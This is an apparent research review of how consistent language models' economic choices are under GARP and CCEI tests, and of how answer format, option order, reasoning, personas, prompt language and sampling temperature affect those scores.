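For instance, a chooser might want the smaller of its two quantities to be as large as possible, and face prices of (1, 2.1) and then (2.1, 1), with options 10 points apart. At the first prices, the two most balanced options are (30, 33.3) and (40, 28.6), and the chooser correctly takes (30, 33.3). At the second prices, it takes (33.3, 30) for the same reason. Each bundle would have cost 96.3 points at the other prices, so the choices count as two contradictory strict preferences and give a CCEI of 0.963. But the first list did not include (33.3,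 30) or any bundle with at least as much of both goods, so the chooser never rejected (33.3, 30).

This false alarm cannot push a consistent chooser's score below 0.9 when options are 10 points apart, or below 0.95 when they are 5 points apart. In the 10-point case, if a bundle costs at most 90 of the 100 points, rounding its spending on the first good up to the next multiple of 10 still leaves enough points for its amount of the second good. Some listed option therefore provides at least as much of both goods, so a chooser who prefers more to less must like its own choice at least as well as the bundle. At e = 0.9, only comparisons with bundles that cost 90 points or less count, so they all reflect the chooser's actual preferences and a consistent chooser shows no violations. The same argument applies at 0.95 when options are 5 points apart.

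Llama's and Qwen's average scores with 21 options were all below 0.95, which is too low to be explained by the coarseness of the list alone. If the 11 options used in 2023 were evenly spaced, coarseness also cannot fully explain the many runs in which GPT-3.5-Turbo scored below 0.9. Even allowing for the gaps between options, these models made choices that no stable preference for more over less could produce.

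### All the questions in one prompt

The single-turn format lowered the small models' scores even more than the list did. When Wang and colleagues asked for all 25 decisions in one prompt, Qwen's average CCEI fell from 0.980 to 0.739 in the risk tasks, and Llama's fell from 0.968 to 0.756 in social choice. Both are close to the level of random allocation. The larger models' scores hardly changed, though they rose slightly in social choice. These rises were statistically significant, so the 75 per cent of single-turn comparisons that the study reports as different from the baseline include two small improvements as well as four large falls.

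Wang and colleagues suggest that the single-turn format does not support step-by-step reasoning well. The model may also match its answers to the wrong prices. In the multi-turn format, the prices for a task come immediately before the answer, but in the single-turn format, the model has to find the seventeenth pair of prices while it writes its seventeenth answer. If it is off by one line, its choices will look erratic even if it follows a sensible rule. Asking the model to repeat each pair of prices before allocating its points would test this.

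The multi-turn format may also inflate a model's score, because the model can see the earlier questions and its answers and continue the pattern. This would make its choices more consistent without showing that it had any preference before the first question. The experiment cannot distinguish this copying from better reading of the prices. Asking each question in a fresh conversation would prevent the copying.

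GPT-3.5-Turbo earned its near-perfect baseline scores in 2023 with everything in one prompt, so that format does not always lead to poor scores. The model did badly when the single prompt also contained lists. Wang and colleagues changed one feature at a time, so they did not measure whether using a single prompt and lists together lowers scores more than either alone.

### Position and irrelevant options

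*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) measured order effects directly, using a much simpler task. It asked 12 models to choose between two investment portfolios, described only by their expected return and their standard deviation, a measure of risk. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and each model completed it with a single token, A or B, without reasoning first.

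The researchers read the probability of each letter from the internal scores of the seven models with publicly available weights. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated these probabilities by asking the same question 20 to 50 times.

One of their tests, which they call reflexivity, offered the same portfolio under both letters. There were 170 such menus. If P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of the two letters, the score is

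1 − |P(A) − P(B)| / (P(A) + P(B)).

The score is 1 if the model splits evenly between the letters and 0 if it always gives the same one.

In another test, they added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the original two. No sensible investor would take it, and its presence should not affect the choice between the others. The researchers compared the odds of choosing A over B with and without the extra option, after averaging over different orders to remove the effect of position. If D is the change in the logarithm of the odds, the score is

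2 / (1 + e^|D|).

A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. On a single menu, a score of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three, and a score of 0.122 means they changed by a factor of about 15.

| Model | Same portfolio twice | Inferior option added | Position decided, trade-offs | Position decided, equal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.122 | 4% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.322 | 16% | 39% |
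| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.644 | 20% | 53% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.824 | 9% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 0.763 | 15% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.327 | 18% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.920 | 14% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.072 | 0.498 | – | – |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.000 | 0.503 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 0.301 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 0.586 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.802 | – | – |

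*Average scores from Buchanan and Foster. The last two columns give the share of menus on which the model chose the same position after the portfolios had changed places. A dash marks models for which they report no such share.*

Nine of the 12 models scored below 0.1 when the two portfolios were identical, which means they almost always gave the same letter. All of the seven open models except Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option. This bias doesn't violate GARP, because a utility maximiser may choose either of two identical options for any reason. Buchanan and Foster point out that the investor ends up with the same portfolio either way.

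Position matters more when it overrides a preference. To test for this, the researchers showed each menu twice, swapping the positions of the two portfolios. When one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk, position determined the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons across the seven open models. When a higher return came with a higher risk, position determined the choice in 14 per cent of comparisons. This rose to 42 per cent when the two portfolios were equally good according to the model's own estimated preferences.

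An indifferent model loses nothing by choosing by position, so the 42 per cent is mostly harmless. The 14 per cent is more serious, because a chooser with a clear preference would have taken the same portfolio both times. It is also the more relevant figure for budget tasks, where no option is better in every respect because more of one good means less of the other.

The two scores are a poor measure of how often position decides a trade-off. Llama 3.1 8B has the best score on both tests, but position decided 14 per cent of its trade-offs, compared with only 4 per cent for Gemma 4, which has the worst score on both. This is partly because the formulas measure how far probabilities move, and they cannot move far in a model whose answers are always close to a coin toss. Llama's internal scores responded to a difference in value roughly forty times less than Gemma 4's did.

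An experiment in the paper's appendix supports this reading. Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk but to express it with different strengths. As the strength rose from 1 to 2 to 4, the score for added options fell from 0.948 to 0.857 to 0.496. A low score can therefore come from strong preferences as well as from inconsistent ones.

The paper also argues that sensitivity to position and sensitivity to added options are closely related, because the two scores are strongly correlated. The published averages give little support for this. The correlation across the 12 models is only about 0.24, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Gemma 2 are clear exceptions in opposite directions.

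The bias towards one letter also depends on the prompt. Ministral's score for identical portfolios rose from 0.088 to 0.725 when the researchers presented the same figures in a compact table. Gemma 2's score fell from 0.797 to 0.173 when they replaced "options" with "portfolios" and "choose" with "select".

These results cannot be converted directly into a CCEI. The portfolio task has no prices and no points to divide, and the models answered every question in a separate session, so they could not use their earlier answers as a guide. The test with an added option is also stricter than utility maximisation. A maximiser must not change its choice when an inferior option appears, but the score also falls if a model still favours the same portfolio but chooses it less often, for example 70 per cent of the time instead of 90.

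GPT-4o scored 0.009 and 0.301 on these tests, but a slightly later version kept a CCEI of about 1 with 21 options. The model's bias towards a position may have been too weak to matter when the options differed clearly, or it may have affected only choices between options near each other on the list, where a mistake barely lowers the CCEI.

Language models have been inconsistent in tests outside economics that also varied the order of presentation. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether five models applied a single ranking of moral principles across 12 sets of dilemmas, which covered six levels of severity, each in two orders. No model did so in all 12 sets, although GPT-5.2 did so in 10 of them. The study concludes that both severity and order matter, but its overall counts do not show how much each contributed.

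### Letting the model reason first

All the failures described so far come from models that had little or no room to work through the question. Reasoning models generate a stretch of intermediate text, often called thinking, before they give an answer. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, compared models with and without this step. They did not use budget tasks. They tested the four axioms of expected utility theory:

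- **Completeness:** the chooser can compare any two options.
- **Transitivity:** its preferences do not run in a circle.
- **Continuity:** its preferences do not jump, so some mixture of a better and a worse option is exactly as good as one in between.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option does not change which of them it prefers.

The score is the share of decisions that satisfy the axioms. Models that could reason before answering scored consistently higher, across developers and sizes. The researchers considered the other models' preferences too incoherent to analyze, and used only reasoning models in the rest of the study.

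Their results also suggest how thinking helps. Without being told to maximise its payoff, the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B switched sharply from choosing a sure amount to choosing a gamble once the gamble's average payoff exceeded the sure amount. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments. Models that wrote out their reasoning chose almost completely rationally, while those that did not made noisy choices and sometimes ignored the probabilities altogether.

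If reasoning models do the same in budget tasks, they should put all 100 points on the asset with the better rate, which would bring their CCEI for risk close to 1. The prediction is harder to make for choices about sharing money with a stranger or buying meat and tomatoes, because no calculation determines how much of each to choose.

Reasoning does not remove every inconsistency. Andrews cites forecasting tests in which models that reasoned at length still gave substantially inconsistent probabilities for logically related events. When Buchanan and Foster told four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio, position had a larger effect on their choices.

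| Model | Position effect, direct answer | Position effect, with reasoning | Equivalent in return, direct answer | Equivalent in return, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.38 | 1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

*The position effect is the advantage of option A in log-odds, from Buchanan and Foster; a negative number favours B. The last two columns divide it by the model's estimated response to one percentage point of expected return.*

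For Llama, an effect of 2.63 means that it was about 14 times as likely to choose A as B when the two portfolios were equally attractive. Part of the increase with reasoning could reflect more decisive answers, since three of the four models also responded considerably more strongly to expected return when they reasoned. The last two columns adjust for this by expressing the effect in percentage points of return. For Llama, being listed first was equivalent to roughly 4.5 percentage points of return when it answered directly and roughly 14 when it reasoned. The effect also grew in the other three models. Buchanan and Foster suggest that models may use their written reasoning to rationalise a bias towards one position instead of correcting it.

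This need not contradict the gains Tak and colleagues found. An instruction to explain a choice differs from a trained thinking mode, and a model can satisfy the axioms more often while still favouring the first option in close cases. None of these experiments measured a CCEI, so the effect of reasoning on the budget-task scores is still a prediction. The most informative test would give one model the same 25 budgets with its thinking mode on and off, and in each mode have it answer freely and also choose from a list shown in both orders.

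## Do assigned personas change the score?

Assigning a persona to a language model has mostly left its rationality score unchanged. In two studies that used the same 25 budget tasks, no demographic or occupational persona had a measurable effect on any model's CCEI. A third study reports that agents given specialist personas scored far worse than random choice, but its figures are hard to reconcile with each other. Personas do change what models choose in some other tasks.

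### Demographic personas

Chen and colleagues changed a few words in GPT-3.5-Turbo's system message, the opening instruction that sets a model's role. Instead of "a human decision maker", they asked it to act as:

- a female or a male decision maker
- a young child or an elderly decision maker
- a decision maker with an elementary school education or a college education
- an Asian or an African American decision maker.

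None of the eight personas significantly changed the model's CCEI in any of the four domains, or how strongly it responded to prices.

The model's estimated preferences did not change either. For social choice, the researchers estimated them by fitting the utility function

U(x₁, x₂) = [αx₁^ρ + (1 − α)x₂^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where x₁ is the decision maker's own payment and x₂ is the stranger's. The weight α is 1 for a purely selfish chooser and 0.5 for one who values both payments equally. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, describes the trade-off between efficiency and equality. At ρ = 1 the chooser cares only about the weighted total, and as ρ falls it cares more about keeping the two payments close together. In the baseline, the pooled estimate of α was 0.735 for people and 0.512 for the model. If GPT-3.5-Turbo had played some personas as more generous than others, α should have differed between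 them.

Chen and colleagues found that demographic groups among their human participants differed in both consistency and preferences, as earlier researchers had found in other samples. A model that imitated these groups accurately would have reproduced some of the differences, so the null result is evidence of poor imitation as well as of a stable score. The researchers suggest that efforts to align models with human ethics, including censoring demographic information, may have made GPT-3.5-Turbo unresponsive to demographic labels.

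A simpler possibility is that the model was dividing its points in proportion to the two numbers in the question, as its baseline choices suggest. The persona does not change those numbers, so the model would give the same answers in every role.

Chen and colleagues also take the result as some reassurance that the model's decision quality shows no algorithmic bias. The result supports this only narrowly, because they asked the model to choose as a member of a group. Bias could also appear in what the model recommends to a member of that group.

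### Occupations and newer models

In 2025, Wang and colleagues tested their four models with the eight demographic personas from the earlier study and six occupational ones. The occupational prompts were much longer than the demographic ones. The mathematician prompt, for example, listed core tasks, such as addressing "the relationships of quantities", and supplementary tasks, such as designing and deciphering encryption systems.

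The 112 comparisons with the baseline covered four models and two domains, with 100 runs per condition. None showed a significant change in the CCEI, and every p-value was above 0.1 after correction for the number of tests.

The two studies with null results share two authors, the budget tasks and the demographic wording, so their findings are not independent. But the second study extended the null result to four newer models, including two small ones whose scores had room to rise or fall.

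The study by Wang and colleagues could still have missed a small effect. They calculated that 24 runs in the risk tasks and 18 in the social tasks would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01, and they ran 100. But they took the expected spread of scores from the 2023 study, and the small models' scores may vary more than GPT-3.5-Turbo's did. For instance, when Llama had to choose from a list, its social score fell by 0.032, with a p-value of 0.033. The study could easily have missed a persona effect of 0.01 or 0.02 on Llama, though a fall of 0.1 or more, like those that lists and single prompts caused in some conditions, would have been hard to miss.

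The instructions may also have limited the effect of personas in the risk tasks. The demographic prompts replaced only the first sentence of the system message, so they kept the instruction to "maximize your payoff", which encourages the same choices in any role. The social tasks instead called for solutions "that you like most", so a persona could more easily affect the answers. Personas made no significant difference there either, so the payoff instruction cannot fully explain the lack of an effect.

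### Different choices, same consistency

A persona can change a model's choices substantially without affecting its CCEI. Suppose a model plays two characters in the social tasks, and each maximises the utility function above with ρ = 0.5. The fair-minded character has α = 0.5 and the self-interested one has α = 0.75. Each divides 100 points at prices (1, 2) and then (2, 1). The first price is the cost of a dollar for the decision maker, and the second is the cost of a dollar for the stranger.

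| Character | Payments at (1, 2) | Payments at (2, 1) | Stranger's average payment | CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-minded, α = 0.5 | (66.7, 16.7) | (16.7, 66.7) | 41.7 | 1 |
| Self-interested, α = 0.75 | (94.7, 2.6) | (40.9, 18.2) | 10.4 | 1 |

*An invented example. Each pair gives the decision maker's payment first and the stranger's second.*

The stranger gets four times as much from the fair-minded character, but both characters have a CCEI of 1. The self-interested character chose (94.7, 2.6) in the first task, when its second bundle would have cost only 77.3 points, so it revealed a preference for the first bundle. Its second choice doesn't contradict this, because the first bundle would have cost 192 points in the second task, more than the character could spend. The CCEI is also 1 for any other α between 0 and 1, as long as α stays fixed for the whole run. Combining one character's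 first choice with the other's second would be a different test, since the choices would come from two sets of preferences.

Wang and colleagues did find that personas changed choices, but in a separate set of economic games. The same four models made decisions in five scenarios:

- **Dictator game:** how much of $100 to give to another player.
- **Ultimatum game, as proposer:** how much of $100 to offer to a player who can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing.
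- **Ultimatum game, as responder:** the smallest offer to accept.
- **Public goods game:** how much of $20 to contribute to a project that benefits the whole group.
- **Bomb risk game:** how many of 100 boxes to open, when each box adds to the payoff but one contains a bomb that wipes it out.

Personas significantly changed the average decision in 100 of 280 comparisons (35.7 per cent). They did so least often for contributions to the public good (12.5 per cent) and most often for the responder's smallest acceptable offer (51.8 per cent). Occupational personas significantly changed the average decision in 48.3 per cent of comparisons, and demographic personas in 26.3 per cent.

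These percentages count how many averages changed, not how much they changed. Some baselines had almost no variation. For example, GPT-4o gave the other player $50 in the dictator game every time, so even a few different answers under a persona could produce a significant result.

The gap between occupational and demographic personas is also hard to attribute to the roles themselves. The baseline instruction in the games was "You are a helpful assistant." A demographic persona added a few words, as in "You are a helpful elderly assistant", while an occupational persona replaced the instruction with "You are a mathematician" and a long list of duties. The occupations may have had more influence because they described a richer character, because the prompt was longer, or because it left out the instruction to be helpful. To help separate these causes, researchers could give the same list to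 a "helpful assistant who works as a mathematician", and an equally long list of neutral duties to a worker with no named occupation.

Every comparison was with the baseline, so the 26.3 per cent does not show that the models played men and women differently. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which male and female personas shifted a model's answers in the same direction. They also cite evidence that a model with a persona tends to sound like an outsider describing a group rather than one of its members. One likely reason is that people rarely state their own demographics when they write, so demographic labels in training text mostly appear where someone else is being discussed. Wang and colleagues advise leaving personas out unless the research question requires them.

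Wang and colleagues conclude that personas affect economic preferences but not economic rationality. That is plausible, but they measured preferences by average decisions in the games and rationality by CCEIs in the budget tasks. They do not report whether the personas changed how the models divided their points in the budget tasks. Chen and colleagues did check this for GPT-3.5-Turbo and found no change in preferences. Neither study therefore shows a persona changing a model's preferences in the budget tasks while its CCEI stays the same. Wang and colleagues could test this with their existing data by comparing the average share of points the models kept for themselves under each persona.

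### Specialist agents that scored below random choice

*Economic Rationality under Specialization* (Wen, 2025) reports the conflicting result. Wen used o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, and wrote each agent's role into its standing instructions. The biotechnology expert was supposed to emphasise safety standards, ethical compliance and research priorities, and the economist to reason from utility maximisation, game theory and cost-benefit analysis. Two "basic" agents had no speciality. Each agent had 100 points to spend on two products at given prices, in 100 runs of 25 tasks.

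| Chooser | GARP violations | Average CCEI | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0.960 | −0.750 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 3 | 0.873 | −0.685 |
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 | −0.459 |
| Basic agent (new) | 70 | 0.850 | −0.770 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 | −0.175 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 | −0.369 |

*Figures as Wen reports them. Wen attributes the first two rows to the 2023 study.*

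Wen concludes that specialisation causes a "rationality shift", in which an agent puts the goals of its field ahead of economic consistency. Andrews cites the study as evidence that role specialisation substantially reduces compliance with GARP.

The violation counts do not support this. The two basic agents had 99 and 70 violations, and the biotechnology expert had 88, so whatever caused these violations was also present when the agent had no speciality. Only the CCEIs clearly separate the specialists from the basic agents, and there are several reasons to doubt them.

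First, the biotechnology expert's two figures are inconsistent if the violations are a count of runs. The 12 runs without a violation would each have a CCEI of 1, contributing 0.12 to the average over 100 runs. For the overall average to be 0.127, the other 88 runs would need to average about 0.008, but the lowest possible CCEI in the 2023 tasks is 0.1. A unit of either good cost between 1 and 10 points in those tasks, so a bundle that cost 100 points in one task would have cost at least 10 in any other. Once the budgets shrink below a tenth of their original size, no comparison counts and no violation can remain.

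Wen describes the task as consistent with the 2023 study but does not list the prices. A run could score 0.008 only if the price of a good changed more than a hundredfold between tasks. The column may count something other than runs, such as pairs of conflicting choices in an average run, or the table may contain an error.

The GPT-3.5-Turbo row has a similar problem. If only three of 100 runs violated GARP, the average CCEI would have to be at least 0.97, but Wen gives 0.873. Neither the violation count nor the average matches the published baseline.

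The last column is unclear too. Wen describes it as the correlation between each agent's decisions and those of the human participants, but the entry for humans is −0.75. It is more likely the correlation between relative quantities and relative prices, which averaged about −0.74 for people across the four domains in the 2023 baseline. If so, the specialists responded only weakly to prices.

Random allocations on the 2023 budgets score about 0.72, so a weak response to prices would not by itself bring a score down to 0.127 or 0.298. Erratic all-or-nothing choices could, and so could an error in recording the answers or matching them to their prices. Wen reports no significance tests and does not print the full role instructions or the agents' answers, which would help distinguish between these explanations.

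Wen's theoretical explanation has a different weakness. It describes a specialist as maximising a weighted sum of two goals,

αL(S, x) + (1 − α)G(x),

where L is success by the standards of the field, S is the degree of specialisation, and G is economic rationality. Here α is the weight on the specialist goal, not on the chooser's own payment. As α rises, the agent is supposed to commit more GARP violations. But GARP is a property of a whole series of choices, so a single bundle x has no GARP score that an agent could trade against safety. And if G is instead some ordinary goal, such as profit, the weighted sum is just another utility function. An agent that maximises it with fixed weights will satisfy GARP however much it cares about safety.

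Extreme caution does not lower an agent's CCEI, although one of Wen's examples is an agent whose CCEI supposedly falls because it rejects every experiment with high risk and high reward. In the risk tasks, the most cautious possible chooser buys equal amounts of both assets, a rule that always passes GARP. A specialist role could lower the CCEI if the agent applied its priorities differently from one task to the next, or if the role made it worse at arithmetic, but Wen's model includes neither effect.

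Wen also reports that the specialists deviated more in "high-risk" scenarios, meaning tasks in which the two prices varied widely, not tasks with uncertain payoffs. The results table does not report these tasks separately. Widely varying prices make a given mistake more costly, so a lower CCEI in these tasks would not show that the role caused it.

### Why the results might differ

Sample size does not explain the conflict, since Wen used 100 runs per condition and so did Wang and colleagues. Scores that were already close to 1 do not explain it either. Although such scores could barely rise, they could still fall, and a drop to 0.127 would have been obvious in any of the four models that Wang and colleagues tested.

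Prompt length alone is also unlikely to be the cause, because even the two small models kept their scores when Wang and colleagues gave them occupational prompts with long lists of duties. The content may matter more, since a list of a mathematician's duties describes a job, whereas Wen's roles came with priorities for making decisions. An agent told to put safety first, then asked to choose between unnamed products A and B, has no information about which is safer. It may make up a different reason in each task, which would make its choices erratic.

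A lack of memory between tasks could have made this worse. Wen reports starting each round in a new conversation to remove the influence of earlier context, and the paper's table uses "rounds" for individual budget tasks. If each task had its own conversation, the agents could not see how they had interpreted A and B before. The models in Wang and colleagues' study could see their earlier questions and answers. This difference might also help explain why even the basic agents violated GARP so often, although it would not explain the gap between them and the specialists.

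Wen's study is therefore weak evidence that personas reduce consistency, but it identifies a kind of persona that the other two studies did not test, one that tells the model how to decide as well as who it is. A convincing test would give one model the same budgets under three prompts: no role, a specialist role with a job description, and the same role with explicit priorities. The researchers would also need to publish the prompts and the raw answers.

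### Instructions to act as a rational investor

A persona with rationality as its stated goal might also make a model more rational. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, tested this on 12 models released in 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They used 16 questions that psychologists had designed to reveal human biases. Six were about preferences, such as attitudes to gains and losses, and ten were about beliefs, such as judgments of probability.

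The prompt began with a one-sentence instruction for the model to think of itself as "a rational investor" who uses expected utility. Averaged over the 12 models, this raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on the preference questions and 3.3 points on the belief questions, though the belief result was significant only at the 10 per cent level. An instruction to act as "a real-world retail investor" lowered the share by 3.9 points on the preference questions and had no significant effect on the belief questions.

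Bini and colleagues also asked the models to label their own reasoning on each question as intuitive or analytical. On the preference questions, the rational-investor sentence made the analytical label 11.4 points more common, and answers with that label were considerably more likely to be rational. The labels are self-reports, so they are limited evidence of how the models reached their answers. The researchers also tried adding either a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility or a summary of the main human biases, but neither combination effectively reduced the models' biases.

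This is not a GARP test, and the difference affects what counts as rational. One of the questions, which comes from Kahneman and Tversky, has two parts:

1. You have received $1,000. Choose between a 50 per cent chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500.
2. You have received $2,000. Choose between a 50 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500.

Both parts offer the same final outcomes, either $1,500 for certain or an equal chance of $1,000 and $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first part and the gamble in the second, so their choice depends on how the options are described. The question resembles the price framing experiment in this respect. Each CCEI is calculated from a run with fixed wording, so a chooser whose preferences depend on the description can still score 1 within each version.

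Bini and colleagues count an answer as rational only if the model takes the certain amount both times. They put a model that gambles both times in the "other" category, even though it made the same choice from identical options. GARP does not require a dislike of risk, so a chooser who consistently prefers to gamble can pass it.

The rational-investor sentence is also more like the instruction to "maximize your payoff" than like a persona such as an elderly person, because it names the standard that the researchers use to mark the answers. The small improvement suggests that such a sentence is not a reliable way to correct a biased model. Its effect on a CCEI remains untested, and Llama-3.1-8B, with a baseline of 0.953 in the risk tasks, would be a better model to test than one that already scores 1.

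## Does the prompt's language or the sampling temperature change the score?

Literature searches found no study that computes the CCEI, or counts GARP violations, for the same model in several languages. Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both used English prompts. They varied the temperature, but settings between 0 and 1 made no measurable difference to the CCEI of any of the five models they tested.

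### Models choose differently in different languages

Language does affect what models choose in simpler tasks. In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 22 languages to choose between 1,000 tokens (an imaginary currency) in a month and a larger number of tokens later. The extra wait ranged from 1 to 36 months and the yearly interest rate from 5 to 200 per cent, which made 63 questions in each language. GPT-3.5 answered each question 100 times and GPT-4 10 times.

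GPT-3.5 chose the larger, later reward 37.2 per cent of the time when prompted in Malay and 6.6 per cent of the time in Russian. The figures for GPT-4 were 29 and 4.9 per cent. Both models are long out of date, so these numbers are weak evidence of how large the effect is today.

The share of offers in which a model chooses the later reward measures its patience, which is a preference, and an impatient model can still be perfectly consistent. Suppose one model accepts the same four of the 63 offers every time, all with long waits and the highest interest rate. It chooses the later reward 6.3 per cent of the time and never contradicts itself. A second model that ignores the offers and waits at random 6.3 per cent of the time has the same share, but it will sometimes accept a smaller reward and refuse a larger one for the same wait.

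It is unclear which of these GPT-3.5 resembled. Goli and Singh found that its willingness to wait depended on the length of the delay but hardly at all on the interest rate. This is odd but not necessarily inconsistent, since a chooser who always takes the earlier payment passes GARP. If the model instead chose at random, waiting at its average rate of 22 per cent, it would have accepted the lower of two rewards and refused the higher in about one in six pairs of questions (0.22 × 0.78 = 0.17). Determining which it did would require the raw answers rather than average shares.

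Another problem is that Goli and Singh had GPT translate the prompts from English, so a difference between Malay and Russian may partly be a difference between two machine translations. The English prompt used the word "tokens", but "chip" is among the most common words in GPT-4's explanations after their translation back into English, so translation probably changed the name of the reward at some stage. The ranking of languages by patience also differed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which makes it harder to treat patience as a stable feature of each language.

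Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, found larger effects in newer models. They told six models to act as a user's assistant and decide whether the user should accept money to wait an extra 60 minutes for an appointment. They varied the payment between €0.10 and €1,000 and estimated the amount at which each model accepted half the time.

| Model | English | French | Dutch | Chinese |
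|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 6.14 | 1.72 | over 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.82 | 3.95 | 2.59 | 4.26 |
| GPT-4o | 5.32 | 7.40 | 10.88 | 4.76 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7.95 | 90.32 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.09 | 16.34 | 29.99 | 5.94 |

*Price in euros for a 60-minute wait, by language of the prompt, from Cedro and colleagues.*

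In 16 of the 18 comparisons, the price was higher in the other language than in English. Cedro and colleagues describe the largest increases as two orders of magnitude, but Llama's price in Chinese was more than a thousand times its price in English. They add that differences in the cost of living do not explain the pattern.

A change in price is also a change in preference. Llama may have accepted every offer above €1 in English and refused every offer below €1,000 in Chinese, which would be consistent within each language. The clearest inconsistency in the study appeared in English, where some models, particularly DeepSeek-V3, tended to refuse round sums such as €10 and €100 even when they accepted slightly smaller ones. Someone who prefers more money to less would not do this. Counting such reversals separately in each language would measure consistency, which comparing prices between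 languages does not.

The prompt's language can also affect how well models predict people's choices about risk. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, gave GPT-4o and o1-mini the age, sex, education, income and city of real survey respondents and asked them to predict which lotteries those people had chosen. For respondents in Hong Kong and Nanjing, they wrote the prompts in both English and Chinese. The predictions were less accurate in Chinese, even though Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. The study measured how accurately the models predicted risk preferences, not how rational the models' own choices were.

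But the Nanjing questions would suit a consistency test. Each offered a safe lottery paying 2 or 1.6 and a risky one paying 3.85 or 0.1, and the chance of the higher payment rose from 10 to 100 per cent across ten questions. Someone who maximises expected utility switches from the safe lottery to the risky one at most once, and takes the risky one in the last question, where it pays 3.85 for certain. Researchers could compare how often a model switches back to the safe lottery in each language.

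Other evidence suggests that some preferences hardly depend on language. In an experiment reported in *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a child from a terminal illness or saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion. The researchers translated the questions into seven languages and estimated a utility for each outcome in each language. The estimates correlated strongly across languages.

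This can be reconciled with the waiting prices. GPT-4o, the only model in both studies, was among the more stable in *Cash or Comfort?*, where its price at most doubled. A correlation can also stay high while a price changes a lot. Most outcomes on a varied list have very different utilities, so small shifts don't change their ranking. But a price marks the point where two options are equally good, and a small shift in utility can move that point a long way.

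The correlations do not measure consistency either, because the researchers asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options. Averaging is sensible for estimating a preference, but it removes much of the erratic behaviour that a GARP test would detect.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give one model the same 25 budgets in each language, keep the temperature and answer format fixed, and compute a CCEI for every run. It is hard to make sure that only the language changes.

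The translation must keep the price framing. A translator who finds "every 1 point returns 0.8 dollars" awkward might write that a dollar costs 1.25 points. In English, that rewording alone lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's CCEI by between 0.10 and 0.30, so it could easily be mistaken for an effect of language. Bilingual readers would have to check each version. Several independent translations into each language and several English paraphrases would also help. If scores differ as much between two French versions as between French and English, the cause is the wording and not the language.

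Number formats also need care. In German and French, 0.8 becomes 0,8, and "1,250" means one and a quarter in German but one thousand two hundred and fifty in English. If a model misreads the decimal mark and compares only the digits after it, 0.8 and 0.25 become 8 and 25, and the worse rate looks better. The same mistake does no harm with 0.8 and 0.2. Errors that affect only some tasks are the kind that produce GARP violations, so a model could lose points for misreading a comma. Running each language twice, once with local number formats and once with English ones, would show whether this happens. So would comprehension questions in each language, like those that Chen and colleagues asked in English.

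Finally, researchers would need to report how often the model failed to give a usable answer in each language. If it breaks the answer format more often in Thai than in English, and researchers discard those answers, the remaining scores may differ less between the two languages than the model's behaviour did. This problem has already occurred in the temperature experiments.

### Temperature between 0 and 1

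Chen and colleagues ran GPT-3.5-Turbo at temperatures of 0.5 and 1 as well as the baseline of 0. In every domain, the CCEI was similar across temperatures. Neither the price correlations nor the average estimated preference parameters changed significantly.

At higher temperatures, the estimates of ρ in the fitted utility function varied more from run to run in all four domains. The model's preferences therefore differed more between runs, but its choices within each run were about as consistent as at lower temperatures.

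Wang and colleagues found that varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on the rationality of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen2.5-7B. The result is most informative for the two small models, because their baseline scores left room for improvement. If random sampling had caused most of Llama's violations in the risk tasks, they should have largely disappeared as the temperature approached 0. They did not, so the model was probably assigning the highest probabilities to inconsistent answers.

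A temperature of 0 makes answers repeatable, but small changes to the prompt can still change them. Cedro and colleagues found a prompt where changing a single space switched Gemini 2.0 Flash's answer from acceptance to refusal, even at temperature 0. Wang and colleagues recommend running models at their default temperature and fixing the random seed, which makes sampling repeatable where the provider supports it.

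### Invalid answers

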